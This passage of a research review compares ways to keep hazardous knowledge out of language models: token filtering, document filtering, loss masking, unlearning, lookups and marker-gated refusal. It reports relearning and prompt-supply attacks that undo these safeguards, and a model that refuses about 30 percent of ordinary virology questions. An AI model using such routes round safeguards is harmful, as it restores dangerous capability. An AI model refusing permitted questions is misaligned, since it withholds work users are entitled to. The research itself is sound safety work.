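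A model can also lose the wording of a fact but keep the fact. In *Learning What to Forget*, a method that acts only on nouns almost matched the learned weights on a measure of word-for-word extraction (0.712 against 0.717). But when a judge marked answers to reworded questions, the noun-only method's net score was less than half that of the learned weights (35.4 against 78.1).

It is also not enough for the unlearned model to give the right tokens a suitably low probability. Koh and colleagues' entropy weighting lowered the average probability of the answer tokens to 0.415, the same as in the model that had never trained on those authors. But two models can make the same predictions and still respond differently to more training. A fairer test would give both models the same further training on related material and compare how quickly the probabilities of the answers rise. If they rise faster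 in the unlearned model, it had not fully lost the answers.

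## Choosing which tokens to withhold from training

Developers who worry that knowledge removed by unlearning will come back can try to stop a model from learning it at all. They could leave out every document that touches on a hazardous subject, but much of the text in those documents is harmless and useful. Withholding only some of the tokens would lose less of that useful text, if developers choose the right ones. If knowledge is concentrated in surprising tokens, surprisal might be an easy way to choose them. The main experiment on withholding tokens chose them by topic instead.

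### Withholding medicine token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they could train were too weak for tests of dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They wanted each model to know as little medicine as possible while keeping its knowledge of other subjects, especially biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

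The researchers had to label every token in the training data. A word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security, so a list of medical words wouldn't have been enough. They began instead with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They used Anthropic's model Claude to pick out the medical features from short descriptions, and 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The researchers then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to capture the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on a sample of these labels and used it to label the rest of the data.

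The selection did not use surprisal. After "insert", the word "the" probably has only a bit or two of surprisal, but a good classifier should mark it as medical. A footballer's surname might have 12 bits of surprisal and would stay in the training data.

The researchers withheld the medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read a medical token but doesn't train it to predict that token. Removal also hides the token from the model by replacing it with a placeholder. For comparison, they trained other models without the documents that a similar classifier had marked as medical.

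They measured the effect by asking how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same surprisal on medical text

For the largest models, removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. These large slowdowns correspond to smaller changes in surprisal, because surprisal falls slowly as compute increases. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered surprisal by 11 percent, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean that the filtered model's surprisal on medical text was about 56 percent higher.

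Loss masking directly affects the quantity that this measure uses, so the researchers also tested the largest models on questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. On everyday health questions, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model. One blamed botulism on bullying and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat, apparently because it had learned the ordinary meaning of "cold" but not the medical one.

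Token filtering also damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. The researchers tested models of 521 million parameters, varying the share of withheld tokens from 3 to 50 percent. At any given surprisal on medical text, the token-filtered models predicted biology papers better. On exam questions, token filtering slightly lowered the largest models' scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

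The likely reason is that medical knowledge is scattered across documents. The document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in them were medical by the researchers' labels, so document filtering discarded a lot of non-medical text. It also missed a lot of medical text, because 77 percent of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. Rathi and Radford cite OpenAI's GPT-2 as an earlier example of how much a model can learn from fragments, since it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

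### Could surprisal do the same job?

These results show that developers can target knowledge by withholding tokens rather than whole documents. They don't show that surprising tokens are the right target, because the experiment withheld surprising and predictable medical tokens together. The paper and its appendices don't break down the withheld tokens by surprisal. A direct test would train three models and withhold the same number of medical tokens from each, choosing the most surprising tokens for the first, the least surprising for the second and a random selection for the third.

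At most, developers could use surprisal to narrow down a selection they had already made with the topic labels. Measuring surprisal requires a trained model, because an untrained one assigns about the same probability to every token. Under a trained model, names and numbers would have high surprisal in every subject, so withholding all of them would damage a new model's knowledge of history and sport as well as medicine.

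Filtering may not require choosing tokens exactly. Rathi and Radford also trained classifiers on labels for whole sentences or whole documents, and these worked only slightly worse as filters. Random errors did more harm, and even a small increase in the share of wrong labels made filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by withholding more tokens, including many harmless ones, since a large enough model can learn the harmless knowledge from what remains. In the models the researchers trained, though, this also did more damage to knowledge of other subjects. Filtering was also roughly ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training.

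### What a model learns from a masked token

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The vet gave the cat ketamine, and soon it was asleep", and a developer masks the loss on "ketamine", the most surprising word. The model doesn't learn to predict the drug's name there. But the name is still in its input when it learns to predict "asleep", so it can learn what ketamine does.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, studied these two roles separately. A token is a target when the model learns to predict it, and context when the model uses it to predict later tokens:

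loss = Σ −log p(target token i, given the context before it)

In ordinary training, the targets and the context are the same text. The researchers replaced about 10 percent of the tokens in the targets, the context or both, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Some replacements were random tokens, which had an average surprisal of about 25 bits. Others were words that a language model chose to fit the preceding text, which averaged 9.5 bits. The original words averaged 5.8 bits.

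The random tokens did more damage as targets, but the plausible words did more as context, probably because a model can learn to ignore an obviously misplaced word more easily than a believable one. This pattern held in three model families. A token's surprisal is therefore a poor guide to what the model learns by reading it.

The researchers then masked the loss on exactly the tokens they knew to be plausible replacements, which repaired none of the damage. Marking those tokens as unreliable in the model's input, while still training the model to predict them, repaired about 40 percent. The experiment used wrong words rather than hazardous knowledge, and masking also removed about a tenth of the model's training targets. Still, it is good evidence that masking a token's loss leaves much of that token's influence in place.

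Rathi and Radford's comparison of masking and removal supports the same conclusion. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models further on medical text until the models could predict it as well as the unfiltered model. The table compares how much text this took with how much was needed by a model that had learned medicine normally and then unlearned it through RMU, which scrambles internal representations.

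| Method | Medical text needed to undo it (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking on medical tokens | 3 |
| Removal of medical tokens | 13 |

Undoing removal took about four times as much text as undoing loss masking. Masking only the surprising medical tokens would probably be even weaker, because the model would still learn to predict the ordinary words around them, such as "asleep".

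### Choosing by loss or rarity

Other training methods do select tokens by surprisal or something close to it, though for different purposes. Rho-1, Lin and colleagues' method, tries to concentrate training on the tokens from which a model has most to learn. It compares the model with a reference model that has already trained on high-quality text:

excess loss = surprisal under the model in training − surprisal under the reference model

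The model then trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. "Mortimer" might have 12 bits of surprisal under both models, so its excess loss would be zero and Rho-1 would skip it. A technical term with 9 bits under the model in training and 2 under the reference model would have an excess loss of 7 bits. The technical term is more worth learning, even though it is less surprising, because the reference model's low loss shows that training can make it predictable.

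A developer could in principle reverse this method to withhold a subject, by using a model that knows the subject well as the reference and masking the tokens with the highest excess loss. But someone would first have to build a model with the hazardous knowledge. The method would also select much of the subject's harmless vocabulary, just as a comparison with a model that had never read about Germany would pick out ordinary German place names.

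The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips a fixed share of tokens regardless of their surprisal, so that the model can't easily reproduce a passage word for word. If it skips every fourth token, a 50-token passage contains about 12 tokens that the model isn't trained to predict. Even if the model gives each of these a probability of 1/2 and predicts the rest with certainty, its chance of reproducing the passage is only 1 in 4,096, below the one-in-a-thousand threshold that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction. The mask has to skip the same tokens in every copy of the passage, or the model could learn the missing ones from another copy. For the same reason, the goldfish loss does little to stop the model from learning a fact that appears in many different wordings.

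Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep every token but try to give more weight to distinctive ones:

weight = (number of times the token appears in the passage) × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + number of recent passages containing it)) + 1)

N is the number of recent passages, 128 in the main experiments. The researchers further trained five models on data that included 100 passages repeated ten times each. When they trained only a small adapter, the longest stretch of a repeated passage that the models reproduced was 14 percent shorter on average than with ordinary training. When they trained all the parameters of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the longest stretch was 58 percent shorter, at 3.5 tokens instead of 8.3.

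Li and colleagues found that stressing rare words reduces verbatim reproduction, the only kind of memorization they measured. Verbatim reproduction depends on common words as well as rare ones, so a model could lose the exact wording while learning the names and figures better. Memorized knowledge can therefore still be concentrated in rare words.

The formula also doesn't reliably do what the researchers intended. A name that appears once, in only one of the 128 passages, gets a weight of about 5.2. If "the" appears in every passage and ten times in that one, each "the" there gets a weight of 10. If the researchers used the formula as printed, it often gave function words more weight than rare names, so the experiment is weak evidence about either kind of token.

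### Looking facts up instead

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, come closer to withholding surprising tokens. Their models look up specific facts in a database instead of memorizing them. From a sentence about Napoleon's birth, such a model can learn that a person has a birthplace, a birth date and a mother. The date, the town of Ajaccio and his mother's name go into the database. Another language model inserts a lookup into the training text before each such detail, and loss masking keeps the model from being trained to predict the detail. After training, the model writes a query where such a fact would go and continues from the answer.

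The masked details are mostly names, dates and places. These often have high surprisal, but the annotating model selects them because they complete a fact. On a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, a model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 percent with lookups, compared with 14.0 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0 percent. The lookup models also did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tests. This supports one practical part of the surprising-token view, that developers can separate specific details from ordinary language with little loss of language ability.

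Deleting entries from the database was enough to make a model forget some of TOFU's invented authors. The method works for facts that fit a simple form, such as a person, a relation and a name, but Zhao and colleagues leave longer and less structured knowledge outside its scope. *KARLA* (2026), a later lookup system, starts from a database the user already has, whereas Zhao and colleagues build theirs from the training text.

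### Filtering whole documents

Research on withholding hazardous knowledge has mostly dealt with whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of terms associated with biological threats and removed documents containing at least two of them, or 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage of training. In another version, they ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless.

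Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the material in WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning it when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Rare technical terms were evidently useful for finding hazardous documents. But the filter withheld those documents in full, so its success doesn't show that the terms themselves held most of the knowledge.

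Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They propose Selective Gradient Masking, which is less sensitive to such errors and works much like Ghosal and colleagues' method of setting aside spare neurons for memorized text.

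The developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Documents clearly about that subject can change only the reserved part. The reserved part is inactive when the model trains on documents that are clearly not about the subject. All other documents can change the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

To test the effect of labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. Most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish had apparently gone into the reserved part.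 With document filtering, a model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any level of general knowledge, their method left the model worse at biology than document filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Training took about 5 percent more compute. Restoring the lost biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for the strictest filter and seven times as many as for RMU.

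Shilov and colleagues then checked how the extra surprisal on biology text was distributed, and found moderate increases across a broad range of tokens rather than extreme increases on a few technical terms. This favours the view that knowledge of a subject is widely spread. But they compared overall distributions and didn't track individual tokens from one model to another, so we can't tell whether the affected tokens would have had high surprisal under a model without biology knowledge.

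### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous information could still use that information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Safeguards added after training helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with information supplied in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

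This is especially a problem when only surprising details are withheld. A name, a quantity or a temperature is short, so someone who finds it elsewhere can easily type it into a prompt. Supplying the background needed to understand and apply it may be much harder, though AI systems that can search and read many documents make this easier.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that developers shouldn't withhold hazardous knowledge at all. They keep hazardous sentences in training but put a special marker before them. They teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. Users of the finished system never receive the marker. They select the hazardous sentences by topic, using a score for how closely each one resembles text about manipulating organisms rather than clinical text.

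With a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions from 79.2 to 17.9 percent. The average score on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. A model trained only to refuse scored 1.9 percent on the hazardous questions, but its average on the ordinary ones fell to 47.9 percent. When it had to write out its answers, the marked model still refused about 30 percent of ordinary virology questions.

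Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford's results partly conflict with this. After being trained to refuse medical questions, their model trained without medical tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They suggest that it had learned to recognize a kind of text missing from its earlier training. However, small models trained with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they might have trouble refusing questions on one branch of medicine while answering questions on another. A drawback of keeping the hazardous knowledge is that anyone who obtains the marked model's parameters obtains that knowledge too.

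### Facts and procedures

Many of these experiments rely on multiple-choice questions or requests for a name or date, which test facts better than skills. A harmful skill may be a procedure made up of ordinary steps, each easy to predict.

Suppose a process has eight familiar steps and works only if someone carries them out in a particular order. A reference model knows the steps but not the order, so it gives equal probability to each step that remains. The first choice has 3 bits of surprisal, the next about 2.8, and the last none. The total is

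log₂(8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 15.3 bits

A random seven-digit phone number carries about 23 bits of information, or 3.3 bits per digit. A rule that withheld the most surprising tokens would therefore choose those digits before any word in the procedure. Common sense would often reduce the procedure's total bits further, because some steps have to come before others.

Withholding surprising tokens could still keep a model from fully learning a procedure that depends on an unusual ingredient or an exact temperature. It would be less effective against a skill that requires judgement, such as noticing that a step has gone wrong and knowing how to correct it. A model might learn that skill from many ordinary examples that contain no hazardous facts.

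Topic labels work better for procedures because they can cover a whole instruction, such as "insert the catheter". But they can miss text that teaches a useful skill without mentioning the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text containing medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would find the text that most improves medical ability. A model may also infer a withheld fact from harmless ones, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified Paris from its distances to other cities.

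One suggested alternative is to estimate how much each piece of training data improves a particular ability and withhold the most influential pieces. If the ability is performing a procedure, this would require testing whether the model can carry out the steps or guide someone through them, since a model could answer questions about individual steps without being able to put them together.
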